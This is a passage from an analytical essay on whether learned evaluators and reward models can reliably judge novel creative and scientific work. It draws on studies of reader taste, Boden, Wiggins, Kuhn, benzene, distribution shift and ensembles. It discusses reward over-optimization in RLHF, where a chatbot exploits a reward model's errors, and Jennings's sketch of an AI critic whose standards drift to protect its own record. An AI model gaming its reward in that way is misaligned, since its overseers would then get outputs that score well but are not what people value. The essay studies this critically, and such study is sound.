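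On writing quality, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of 150 pairs, and the lay readers did in 44.0%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, separately on the works of each of 30 living authors. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of 90 pairs, and the lay readers did in 68.9%. The gap between the groups shrank from almost 39 percentage points to less than 7. How much experts and lay readers disagree evidently depends on what they are comparing, so nobody can measure the gap once and correct for it everywhere.

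The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective and about what particular images or sentence rhythms contributed.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured agreement within each group with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality, the experts' kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67, while the lay readers' was between 0.07 and 0.22. If two judges would agree on half the pairs by chance, experts agreed on roughly 70% to 84% of pairs and lay readers on 54% to 61%. The lay verdict of 44.0% is therefore weak evidence of a taste for AI prose. Coin flips on 150 pairs would produce a split at least that uneven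 about one time in six. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 68.9% after fine-tuning.

The experiment is a limited guide to judging new work because the task was to imitate established styles and the experts' similar training may explain some of their agreement. Their standards were also not entirely settled. When interviewed after learning which passages were AI-written, one writer worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and having missed something more unusual.

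Differences in taste between groups of readers may explain why studies of AI fiction contradict one another. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reanalysed five datasets containing 1,471 stories and judgements from 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and recorded which features the predictions relied on most.

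Marco and colleagues sorted the readers into two clusters by these features, without using any information about expertise. Most lay readers fell into one cluster and most critics and professional writers into the other, while literature students were split between the two. Readability and sentence structure mattered more to the mostly lay cluster, while themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotional tone mattered more to the mostly expert one. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

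Preference for AI stories ranged from about 58% in a dataset with lay readers to about 2% in one with experts. This difference can't be attributed to the readers alone, because the stories differed too. The lay readers compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while the experts compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. The clusters are better evidence than the percentages, but the two datasets that used critics and other literary professionals had only 13 readers between them.

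Training an evaluator on pooled votes is risky when groups of raters disagree. Suppose 80 lay readers and 20 experts compare two stories, and 44% of the lay readers and 83% of the experts prefer story A. Story A gets about 52% of the votes, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a score difference of 0.07, almost a tie. The experts' votes alone would put story A ahead by about 1.6, and the lay readers' alone would put story B ahead by about 0.24. The pooled score doesn't reflect either group's preference, and recruiting more readers in the same proportions would not fix this.

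### Who recognizes promising new work

If experts and lay readers disagree, one way to choose between them is to test who better predicts a later outcome. Berg (2016) had 339 circus professionals forecast how well new acts would do with audiences. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 were performers who create acts, 120 were managers, and 42 did both jobs. Roberto (2016) reports that Berg checked the forecasts against the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members.

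The creators were poor at predicting the success of their own acts, but they predicted the success of other people's acts better than the managers did. Their advantage was especially large for unconventional acts. The managers tended to undervalue novel acts and favour conventional ones. Government Executive's *The Best Judge of an Employee's Ideas Isn't a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016) reports that managers did no better than people with no circus background.

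These results complicate the advice to use experts, because the managers were experts too. Berg suggests that managers and laypeople may rely too heavily on conventional views of what makes an act succeed, whereas creators spend more time generating varied ideas and so may notice new ways to succeed. A model trained on past successes seems more like the managers than the creators, although Berg studied only people. He also tested only success with audiences, and an act that audiences disliked could still have given another performer the idea for a better one.

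People may also undervalue new ideas because novelty makes them uneasy. In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) asked why people reject creative ideas they say they want. In two studies, they found that people who felt uncertain were biased against creativity relative to practicality. People could have this bias without expressing it openly. In the second study, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Bias Against Creativity?*, participants' stated attitudes to creativity did not differ, but those with a low tolerance for uncertainty rated an innovative running shoe as less creative.

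The shoe result suggests that discomfort can distort people's judgement of how creative something is, as well as their desire for it. Scoring novelty and value separately might therefore not keep the bias out of either score. Mueller and colleagues did not study the people who label training data for evaluators, but time pressure and uncertainty could plausibly lead some of them to favour the safer option too.

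### What "reliable" can mean when people differ

According to Premise 2, an evaluator's scores are unreliable on unfamiliar outputs. A reliable score for correctness would match the facts. For the other kinds of value, what counts as reliable depends on the standard, which a developer has to choose.

A developer can have the evaluator forecast an outcome, such as ticket sales or citations. Berg's study shows that this can settle disagreements between judges, but the developer must also choose when to measure the outcome. A good forecast of how people would receive Van Gogh's paintings in 1890 would differ greatly from one for 1990. The evaluator can also predict how opinion will divide. If it gives a story a 60% chance of beating its rival, and about 60% of the intended readers prefer that story, the evaluator is reliable even though the other 40% disagree. The Bradley-Terry formula already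 produces such probabilities, but they are meaningful only for the population of readers who supplied the choices.

The most common way to test an evaluator is to measure how often it makes the same choice as a person. Disagreement between people limits how high that rate can go. Suppose that, in every pair of familiar stories, 80% of experts prefer the same one. Two experts picked at random will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. An evaluator that always picks the majority's favourite will match a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time, and no evaluator can do better. An evaluator that scores 68% agrees with experts about as often as another expert would.

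If the experts instead split 60 to 40 on more novel stories, two experts will agree only 52% of the time, and the best possible evaluator will match a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time. Its measured accuracy falls from 80% to 60% even though it still picks the majority's favourite in every pair. A drop in accuracy on novel work therefore supports premise 2 only if it is larger than the drop that human disagreement would produce on the same work. To check this, researchers need several independent judgements of each novel output, not just one label per pair.

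## Whether new kinds of work need new standards

According to premise 3, existing standards don't capture some of the value of novel work. If that is true, collecting more expert opinions won't help, because the experts judge by those same standards.

### Boden's argument

A program can often produce good work without judging anything. Boden points out that if a programmer defines an accepted style well enough, people will value whatever the program produces in that style. The grammar for Prairie houses, for example, needs no separate test of quality because its rules already exclude bad designs.

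Changing the rules removes that protection, and the new outputs may have no interest or value. Boden gives this as a main reason why most creative programs of the 1990s explored a space without changing its rules. A program that does change the rules has to evaluate the results, and in her view it must use criteria at least partly different from those of the old space.

Boden argues that programmers must first express the relevant values. This applies even to evolutionary programs whose standards evolve, because the program still has to detect the features that matter. If a music program represents pitch and rhythm but not loudness, no standard that evolves inside it can reward a crescendo. Learned evaluators also can't reward features they don't represent.

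Values also shift, as Bach's periods of neglect show. Boden thinks scientific standards such as coherence and experimental verification vary less than artistic ones, though she adds that even the discovery of dinosaurs took several years of scientific and nationalistic negotiation.

Boden sees none of this as an obstacle in principle. For her, the ultimate vindication would be a program whose ideas perplex or even repel people at first, but which then persuades them that the ideas are valuable. The program would presumably need to persuade them with reasons they already accept, so some existing standard would still have to apply.

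Much therefore depends on the words "at least in part". A new kind of work might need a new criterion of value, or only a new way of recognizing that it meets an old one.

### The benzene ring

Wiggins separates the evaluation rules, E, from the rules that define the space and from the creator's technique, because being a chorale is not the same as being a good chorale. E can apply to any concept in the universe, including those outside the current space, so someone can change the rules that define the space and still judge the result by the old E.

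His example is benzene, a compound of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms. The accepted rules of structure allowed for chains of carbon atoms but not rings. In 1865 August Kekulé broke those rules by proposing that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists judged the proposal by whether it explained the chemical data, a test that had nothing to do with shape, and it did better than the older proposals.

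Much of the data were counts of isomers, compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements. All six positions on a ring are alike, so swapping one hydrogen atom for a chlorine atom gives the same compound wherever the chlorine goes. Swapping two gives three possible compounds, because the second chlorine can be next to the first, one place further along, or opposite. In a symmetrical open chain of six carbon atoms, even a single swap could give three compounds, with the chlorine at an end, next to an end, or in the middle. The historian Rocke reports that by 1864, attentive chemists had begun to see the ring's pattern of one compound after a single swap and three after a double swap.

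The same test later counted against part of Kekulé's proposal. His ring had alternating single and double bonds, so two neighbouring bromine atoms could be separated by either a single or a double bond. As the scientific video publisher JoVE explains, this implied two forms of the compound, but chemists isolated only one. Kekulé replied that the molecule switches between the two forms too rapidly for them to be separated. Chemists now know that this explanation is wrong.

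Benzene is a good example for Wiggins, but it also shows that having the right criterion isn't enough. According to Rocke, chemists in 1861 and 1862 thought they could distinguish two isomers of benzene itself, and believed in a related compound with only five carbon atoms. These supposed facts ruled out any ring hypothesis until further research overturned them in 1863 and 1864. Even an evaluator with the right E would have rejected the ring in 1862. A reward model that reads only the text of a proposal has a further disadvantage, because it has no new data to test the proposal against.

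### Outputs that break the rules

Wiggins calls an output aberrant if a creator's technique produces it but the rules of the space exclude it. He chose the negative word because people in the arts are often hostile to changes in accepted styles.

Suppose a composer writes ten pieces that break the rules of her style. If all ten are valuable according to E, the aberration is *perfect*, and Wiggins suggests expanding the rules of the style to include them. If only some are, the aberration is *productive*. The rules should expand just enough to admit the good ones, and the composer should adjust her technique so that it stops producing the others. If none are, the aberration is *pointless*, and only her technique needs to change.

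The procedure works only if E is right about pieces that break the rules. If a learned evaluator replaces E and marks down everything outside the old style, every aberration will look pointless. Wiggins's remedy would then train the generator to stay within the style, and the generator would stop producing the pieces that could have revealed the evaluator's mistake. An evaluator that overrates strangeness would instead admit worthless pieces into the style.

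Wiggins notes that creators sometimes split over a change of rules, as when tonal harmony stayed common long after modernism arrived in music, and he infers that the two sides must have had different evaluation rules. He then asks how discovering new ideas can change E, but leaves that question for future work. His answer to Boden therefore covers only cases where E stays fixed, and the benzene example alone doesn't show how common those cases are.

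### Criteria that outlast a scientific revolution

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn studied larger upheavals, in which scientists replaced a whole framework of theory and practice. In his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he wrote that such upheavals usually change the criteria for a good solution significantly, so each side argues partly in a circle. That would support premise 3.

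His later account is milder. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five characteristics of a good theory:

- accuracy, or agreement with existing observations
- consistency, both internally and with other accepted theories
- broad scope, beyond what the theory set out to explain
- simplicity, in bringing order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected
- fruitfulness, in leading to new findings

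In *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, McMullin quotes Kuhn as calling such values "permanent attributes of science", provided that the list is short and the descriptions vague. Kuhn accepted that scientists have changed how they interpret and weigh these values, but thought these changes usually came after a change of theory and were smaller than the change of theory itself.

Shared criteria can still fail to settle a choice. Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which assumed a stationary earth to explain how stones fell and water pumps worked. Which system was simpler depended on how one measured simplicity. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of the motions, and Ptolemy needed two,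 but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

Changing only the weights given to different criteria can reverse a choice between theories. Suppose an evaluator measures accuracy and fruitfulness perfectly. An established theory scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for fruitfulness, and its new rival scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% and fruitfulness for 20%, the established theory wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If scientists later weigh the two equally, the rival wins by 0.75 to 0.60. The evaluator's overall ranking would have been wrong even though it scored both theories correctly on both criteria. This is a reason to have it report a separate score for each criterion.

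*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a more radical claim by the philosopher Okasha, who applied Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining rankings, to Kuhn's criteria. He concluded that no method meeting certain desirable conditions can turn separate rankings for accuracy, simplicity and so on into one overall ranking. For example, suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, scope ranks them B, C, A, and simplicity ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A reward model avoids the cycle by giving each theory a single number, but this requires a fixed weighting of accuracy against scope, which is the part of the standard that Kuhn thought could change.

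McMullin also argues that some scientific revolutions change the criteria for judging theories more than others do. The discovery of X-rays changed what physicists expected from their equipment but not how they assessed theories. Priestley and Lavoisier, who disagreed about combustion, seem to have applied the same sorts of criteria, though perhaps with different weights. But Galileo's followers used measurement, mathematics and idealized cases in ways that Aristotle's followers thought illegitimate. McMullin finds some common ground even there, since Galileo first attacked Aristotle's physics on its own terms, then offered an alternative whose advantages an Aristotelian might have come to admit. The philosophers Laudan and Shapere accept that criteria change gradually and for reasons, but they see no limit in principle to how much the criteria could change.

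### Geometry and atonal music

Non-Euclidean geometry mostly supports Wiggins, at least on correctness. The old test was freedom from contradiction, and Saccheri had found no contradiction when he called his results repugnant. That didn't prove there were none, but nineteenth-century mathematicians settled the matter by translating the new geometry into Euclid's. In one translation, a "point" is a point inside a given circle, and a "line" is a chord of that circle. Through a point that isn't on a given chord, many other chords pass without meeting it, so the parallel postulate is false. With suitable definitions of distance and angle, Euclid's other axioms hold. Any contradiction in the new geometry would therefore also be a contradiction in Euclid's, so anyone who trusted Euclid had to accept that the new geometry was consistent too.

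Mathematicians had expected axioms to be both consistent and evidently true of real space, but they gradually dropped the second requirement. Euclid's geometry had seemed to meet both standards, so an evaluator trained only on work in that tradition would have had no way to tell which was essential. Consistency alone is also a poor guide to value, because anyone can invent endless consistent systems that nobody would want to study. Non-Euclidean geometry gained much of its value later, notably when Einstein used curved geometry in his theory of gravity.

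Atonal music is a harder case for Wiggins. Tonal music has a home note, and listeners hear other notes and chords as moving away from it or back towards it. They can judge a tonal piece by whether it returns to that note convincingly. This standard doesn't apply to atonal music, which has no home note. An evaluator that relied on it would mark down every atonal piece alike, which is the situation Boden describes.

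A defender of Wiggins could say that the return home was only one way to make a piece coherent, and that atonal pieces achieve coherence in other ways, such as by repeating a pattern of intervals. That may well be right, but it is hard to test. Chemists could count isomers whatever they thought of rings, whereas the coherence of a piece depends on what listeners can hear in it. A listener who has learned to follow intervals may hear order where another hears none, and it isn't clear whether the first has a new standard or has become better at applying the old one. The long survival of tonal harmony also suggests that many musicians and listeners never made this change, so a developer would have to decide which listeners' judgments should count.

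### Evaluators that change their own standards

If standards change, an evaluator with fixed ones will eventually become outdated. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, proposes a system that revises its own standards, an ability he calls creative autonomy. The system must judge work without consulting anyone at the time, start and guide changes to its standards without anyone telling it when or how, and do neither purely at random.

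Jennings sketches a system that begins with no taste of its own. It learns what each of several critics likes and forms its opinions by blending theirs, with more weight on the critics it favours. It starts to develop independent standards when it has past successes to protect, which Jennings likens to pride. Suppose a favoured critic praises one of its early works and then condemns a very similar one. The system must record the critic's taste accurately, but its design prevents it from sharply downgrading its own best work. It resolves the conflict by adding a standard of its own that still favours the early piece.

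A second mechanism involves faulty explanations. When someone asks the system to explain a favourable judgement of a piece, it may give a simplified reason that doesn't match how it reached that judgement. That reason then becomes part of its standards and influences later judgements.

Neither mechanism gives us reason to think the new standard is an improvement, since one protects the system's record and the other turns a mistake into a rule. After enough such changes, the standards could lose their connection to anything people value.

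Jennings's best answer to this worry is that the system interacts with other creators and critics. It is designed to keep its judgements reasonably close to those of critics it rates highly, so its style can become unusual while remaining recognizably part of the field. He argues that people also develop their own style by responding to others. The system needs several critics, because with only one it would be little more than a distorted copy of that critic, who could also manipulate it.

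This might stop one system from drifting away from its group, but the whole group could still drift. Jennings allows for a society made up entirely of AI creators, and nothing would tie that society's standards to human ones. Human critics wouldn't guarantee good standards either. Jennings presents the design as a sketch that has yet to be demonstrated empirically, and he concedes that his system changes its standards only in reaction to others, whereas human creators also change theirs on their own initiative.

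### The criterion and its usual signs

Wiggins's reply helps a learned evaluator only if the evaluator has learned the criterion that survives the change of rules. McMullin distinguishes the goals of science, such as accurate prediction and explanation, from the marks by which scientists recognize theories likely to achieve them, such as coherence and unifying power. A mark deserves trust if it has worked in the past or there is a good argument for why it should work, and ideally both.

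Examples alone may not distinguish the standard for accepting work from features that accepted work happens to share. Suppose every accepted structure in an evaluator's training data is a chain of carbon atoms. The evaluator could score well on held-out structures from the same period by preferring chains, but it would then reject the ring structure of benzene. If it had learned to compare the number of isomers a structure allows with the number chemists had found, it could have accepted the ring on the evidence available in 1864.

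*Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* argues that Kuhn regarded accuracy, simplicity and the other criteria as the goals of science, not as means to some further end. Even on this reading, learning the criteria from examples remains a problem. Kuhn held that scientists learn them from different examples and so interpret them differently, which lets two scientists with the same values rationally choose different theories. Two learned evaluators could likewise disagree about the first ring even if they had agreed on every chain.

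A developer could look for this difference by training an evaluator on judgements made before a known change of rules, then testing it on later work that broke the old rules. The test would need to include work that experts eventually rejected as well as work they accepted. Otherwise, an evaluator that scored all unusual work highly would pass. The underlying language model would also have to predate the change, because a model trained on modern chemistry textbooks, for example, has already learned that benzene is a ring.

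## What happens to scores outside the training data

A learned evaluator returns a score for any output it can process, however little that output resembles its training data. An evaluator trained only on chains of carbon atoms would still have scored Kekulé's ring. Premise 2 is that such scores are unreliable. This could be true even if nobody selects outputs for their high scores, so it is worth testing before considering optimization.

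### Covariate shift and missing support

Suppose an evaluator learns from 900 sonnets and 100 haiku, and a developer then uses it on 100 sonnets and 900 haiku. The mix of poems has changed, but if readers would still judge each poem the same way, statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The evaluator may make more mistakes because it had fewer haiku to learn from. But its training data do include some haiku, and the developer can give those examples more weight. If the readers' standards change too, as premise 3 supposes, statisticians call it *concept shift*.

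A bigger problem arises when the new outputs include free verse and the training data had none. The *support* of a training distribution is the set of outputs that had some chance of appearing in it. Free verse is outside the support, and reweighting can't help because there are no examples of it to reweight.

Zhao gives a short proof that no learning method can guarantee good results in this situation without further assumptions. Let P be the distribution of training inputs, Q the distribution of new inputs, and A a set of inputs with

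P(A) = 0 and Q(A) > 0.

Two groups of readers could agree about every poem outside A and disagree about every poem in A. Both groups would produce the same training data, so any method would produce the same evaluator for both. Its verdict on any poem in A would be wrong for one group. If verdicts are either "good" or "bad" and A makes up 20% of the new poems, the evaluator's errors on A, added across the two groups, equal 20% of the new poems. The evaluator therefore misjudges at least 10% of the new poems for at least one group.

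The proof places no limits on what readers might like in free verse. Real readers probably like some of the same things in free verse as in sonnets, so an evaluator may be able to predict some of what they like in free verse. How much it can predict depends on what its examples have in common.

### When depth and polish always match

Suppose readers rate essays from 0 to 10, and an evaluator predicts their ratings from two qualities:

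score = w_d × depth + w_p × polish.

In the training data, depth and polish always match. An essay rated 6 on both gets a score of 6 whenever the two weights sum to 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fit the data perfectly, as do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Both pairs also have the same held-out accuracy if the held-out essays follow the same pattern.

Now someone submits a profound but clumsy essay, with depth 9 and polish 2. Since w_p = 1 − w_d, its score is

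9w_d + 2(1 − w_d) = 2 + 7w_d.

If neither weight is negative, the score could be anything from 2 to 9. The essay scores higher than an ordinary one with 5 for both qualities if w_d is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and lower if w_d is below that. Nothing in the training data favours either result.

Training will still settle on some pair of weights. If both start at zero, a standard method will raise them by the same amount at every step, because depth and polish are always equal. Both weights will end at 0.5, which gives the clumsy essay a score of 5.5. The evaluator reports this score in the same form as its well-founded scores for ordinary essays, so a user can't tell that it came from the starting weights and not from any reader's opinion.

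More essays like those in the training data would not help determine w_d, but one comparison involving an essay whose depth and polish differ could narrow its range considerably. Suppose readers consistently prefer an essay with depth 6 and polish 3 to one with 5 for both. Then 3 + 3w_d must be greater than 5, so w_d is above 2/3, and the clumsy essay's score must lie between about 6.7 and 9.

An output can also be outside the support of the training data without causing this ambiguity. If no training essay scored above 7 on either quality, an essay that scored 9 on both would be unlike anything in the data, but every pair of weights that sums to 1 would give it a 9. The ambiguity appears when a new output separates qualities that went together in the training data. Kekulé's ring separated two such qualities, because it fit the chemical evidence but was not a chain.

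### Accuracy on supported and unsupported responses

In practice, the loss of accuracy can be large. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured it for chatbot responses in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they trained a "gold" reward model on 57,000 preference pairs and treated its judgments as correct. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning, with a smaller model's scores as the reward, and collected all the responses it produced during training.

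To sort these responses, they also trained the smaller model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in its own preference data. They called a response supported if every token in it had some chance of following the ones before it, and unsupported otherwise. They treated any probability below 0.0001 as zero.

Dai and colleagues paired each response with the original chatbot's answer to the same prompt, and checked whether the smaller reward model gave the higher score to the same answer as the gold model did. They repeated the experiment three times with different random seeds.

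| Run | Accuracy on supported responses | Accuracy on unsupported responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The model's accuracy on supported responses was close to its accuracy on ordinary test pairs. Its average accuracy fell from about 74% to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Human disagreement can't explain the drop, because the gold model always gives the same result for the same pair.

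The gold model is also the main weakness of the experiment. It too was trained on a limited set of preferences, so its scores for strange responses may be wrong, and the smaller model could be right when the two disagree. Another difficulty is that the responses came from reinforcement learning, which favours whatever the smaller model overrates. This probably made the unsupported responses harder for that model to score accurately than unfamiliar responses from another source. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly separate premise 2 from premise 4.

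It also defines unfamiliarity by wording, so a response with a bizarre misspelling can count as unsupported and an original idea in plain English can count as supported. The results are good evidence that reward models lose accuracy on unusual text, but only indirect evidence about their accuracy on unusual ideas.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A developer might hope that an evaluator with a very small average error could not go badly wrong anywhere that matters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that it can. Their theorem is about a system that samples responses from a language model and uses a reward model to choose one. It needs three quantities:

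- The error ε² is the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true value, over the responses that the language model ordinarily produces.
- The coverage coefficient C measures how rarely the language model produces the responses that an ideal system would give. If the ideal response turns up once in 400 samples, C is 400.
- The regret is how much less true value the system gets, on average, than the ideal system.

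Huang and colleagues show that for any method of choosing, and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case with error no greater than ε² and coverage coefficient no greater than C in which

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²).

The same average error can cause more regret when the best responses are rarer. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret is at least 0.05 when C is 16 and at least 0.25 when C is 400.

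As an extreme case, suppose a language model produces 400 different responses equally often, and one of them is worth 1 while the rest are worth 0. A reward model that gives every response a 0 is right 399 times out of 400. Its average squared error is 1/400, or 0.0025, so its root-mean-square error is the same ε of 0.05. But the scores don't distinguish the good response from the rest, so a system relying on them can only guess, and its regret is almost 1.

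The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't show that real reward models' errors fall on the best responses. Huang and colleagues also give a method whose regret never exceeds a constant multiple of √(C × ε²), so a small error keeps regret low when good responses are common. Novel work of high value is likely to be rare among a generator's ordinary outputs, which makes C large and the bound weak. A developer also may not know ε, because the reward model's test pairs often come from other generators.

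### What pretraining adds

The depth and polish evaluator learned only from its ratings. A reward model also draws on its language model's pretraining, which includes reviews of clumsy but profound books. That pretraining might lead it to put more weight on depth even if no preference pair separated depth from polish. Zhao's proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when nothing else constrains the answers outside the support. Zhao adds that broad pretraining makes many new situations less foreign to a model, but that the training mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to tell which situations it covers.

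Some tests on new domains are encouraging. The reward model in *OpenReward* (2025) learned from only 27,000 examples and looks up outside evidence before judging a long answer. It substantially outperformed two strong reward models on benchmarks unlike its training data. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to reason over the evidence it retrieves. That ability would help in judging a new claim that existing sources can confirm or refute, but it would help less with a new kind of poem.

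Other gains are small or uneven. *RM-OPD* (2026) combines specialist evaluators from three domains into one evaluator that writes out its judgement. On ordinary chat, which is outside those domains, the combined evaluator scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the model it started from. On creative writing, it beat a version trained on all three domains together by 5.3 points at picking the best of several responses, but lost to that version at comparing two responses, 65.0% to 67.7%. Because the result reverses with the question format, it is weak evidence that either version has learned what makes writing good.

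How well a scorer works outside its training data also depends on what has changed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to tell successful from failed attempts by AI agents at various tasks. It measured how often a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. On attempts by an agent model absent from training, the scorer reached 0.795 after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two, close to the 0.86 for familiar models. On tasks from an unseen benchmark, it did no better than a version without the training, however many benchmarks the training covered. A new kind of work seems closer to an unseen benchmark than to an unseen agent model.

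Broad training helped in one small example from robotics. *RoboScape-R* (2025) tested a reward based on a world model, which had learned from a large amount of data to predict what happens next in a scene. In an unfamiliar scene, this reward still tracked a successful attempt, while a separate reward module that had not been trained on that scene gave meaningless scores. The robots in these tests were doing recognizable tasks among unfamiliar objects, where success still meant the same thing.

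Ordinary benchmarks may not show which evaluators will stay accurate outside their training data. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts from six benchmarks to be more varied and complex, and collected responses from 20 language models. They then compared ten reward models in pairs, picked the ten cases where each pair disagreed most strongly, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which model was right. The top reward model agreed with Claude in 91.6% of its cases and the bottom one in 24.9%.

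The average over the ten models had to be near 50%, because when two models prefer opposite answers only one can be right, so the 24.9% is less bad than it looks. The order of the models is more informative. A recent Skywork model came last, although it had done markedly better on RewardBench 2, a standard fixed benchmark, and an older Skywork model came first. Because Claude is also a learned evaluator, its verdicts are stronger evidence that rankings change on contentious cases than of which models are best.

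Like the tests of Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge, all of these tests apply an evaluator to a new subject, task, agent or scene. They don't separately measure how it scores work that breaks the conventions of its field.

### What disagreement between evaluators can detect

Unreliable scores would do less harm if an evaluator could detect when an output was too unfamiliar to judge, but the score itself doesn't show this. If a reward model predicts that 95% of readers will prefer one story to another, the 95% describes readers' expected preferences, not how much evidence the model had about stories of that kind.

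A common remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of evaluators trained separately on the same data. If several sets of weights fit the data equally well, members may learn different ones, and differences in their scores show that the data didn't settle the weights. For example, five essay evaluators might have depth weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They would all give a 5 to an ordinary essay with 5 for both qualities, but they would give the clumsy, profound one 2.7, 4.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 8.3.

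Real reward models show the same pattern. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, which controlled the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained each copy five times on the same preferences, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models. On familiar pairs of summaries, the largest versions averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of just 0.8 points.

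The differences appeared when each reward model chose the best of several new responses. Reward models built from other pretrained copies rated its choices significantly lower than it did. With 16 responses to choose from, two reward models from different copies chose different responses more than half the time. Models that shared a pretrained copy agreed more. The preference data hadn't fully determined the scores, and the rest depended on pretraining, which varied with a random seed. These models were small by current standards, but the differences persisted as Eisenstein and colleagues increased their size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

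An ensemble can penalize disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of its members' scores from their average. The clumsy essay's average is 5.5 and its standard deviation is about 2, so its adjusted score is about 3.5. The ordinary essay still scores 5, so it ranks higher. This protects a developer from outputs that one faulty member overrates, but it also penalizes outputs that are hard to judge. If readers would have given the clumsy essay an 8, the ensemble has rejected the better essay. A developer looking for new work could instead have a person read the outputs on which the members disagree.

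### When every member makes the same mistake

Ensembles detect only the errors on which their members differ. Suppose the summaries in every training pair have between 50 and 100 words, and readers always prefer the longer one. Five reward models trained on these pairs may all learn that longer is better. If they do, they will all give a very high score to a 1,000-word summary, even if it is a bad one.

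Eisenstein and colleagues found such mistakes in practice. Their models all favoured summaries that were much longer than typical examples, although readers had only slightly preferred longer ones. They explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but understate it far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same trend in the same direction. The 9-and-9 essay is a harmless version of this. Every pair of weights gave it a 9, but their agreement doesn't show whether readers valued such essays that highly.

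Averaging evaluators' scores can't remove an error they all share. Suppose each evaluator's error is a shared 2 points plus a random part with a standard deviation of 1. If the random parts are independent, averaging 25 evaluators reduces the random part's standard deviation to 1/√25, or 0.2, but the shared 2 points remain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this for training. As an ensemble grows, a generator trained on its average score approaches the one that would be best under that average, which still includes any bias the members share.

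Using more varied reward models in an ensemble helps somewhat. Eisenstein and colleagues had a larger reward model compare summaries chosen from 64 candidates with those of the starting generator. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. But even the separately pretrained members were trained on samples from the same collection of web text and on the same preference data. AI judges from different companies also learn from much of the same public writing, so their agreement that an unusual poem is bad may be closer to one judgment than to several independent ones.

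### Ranges and abstention

Another approach attaches a range to each score. Suppose readers' average rating fell within 1.5 points of the evaluator's prediction for 90% of held-out stories. A developer can then report each new prediction as plus or minus 1.5 points. This is a simple form of *conformal prediction*. With a small adjustment for the number of held-out stories, the ranges will contain the true rating at least 90% of the time, whatever kind of model made the predictions.

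The guarantee holds only if the new stories are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that someone could shuffle the two sets together without changing the odds. That fails for a new kind of story. Zhao describes a repair for covariate shift that weights each held-out case by how much more common its kind has become:

weight = Q(x) / P(x).

In the earlier example, haiku went from 10% of the poems to 90%, so each haiku gets a weight of 9 and each sonnet gets about 0.11. For free verse, P(x) is zero, so the weight has no finite value. Reweighting works when familiar kinds of poem become more or less common, but it fails for kinds that the training distribution doesn't include. Estimating the weights is also hard for anything as complicated as a text, and Zhao calls it an out-of-distribution problem itself.

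An evaluator can also *abstain*, declining to score an output that seems too unfamiliar. The developer then has to track both the error rate on the outputs the evaluator scores and its coverage, the share of all outputs that it scores. Zhao points out that a medical model that refuses every image from a new scanner can have an excellent error rate and still be useless to a hospital with that scanner.

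An evaluator can abstain only if it has a way to recognize unfamiliar outputs, such as Dai and colleagues' test for unsupported tokens. During training, they gave every unsupported token the lowest possible value so that the chatbot would learn to avoid it. This keeps a generator to outputs that the reward model scores more accurately, but it also discourages writing anything that the preference data didn't contain. Because the test is applied to tokens, it would not flag a radical proposal written in conventional prose.

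In a search for new work, the outputs on which an evaluator abstains may be the ones the developer most wants, so discarding them would defeat the purpose. If the evaluator abstains on 100 of 1,000 drafts and sends those to an editor, it helps the editor, who doesn't have to read the other 900, but the editor must still judge the most unfamiliar drafts.

### Training on discovered failures

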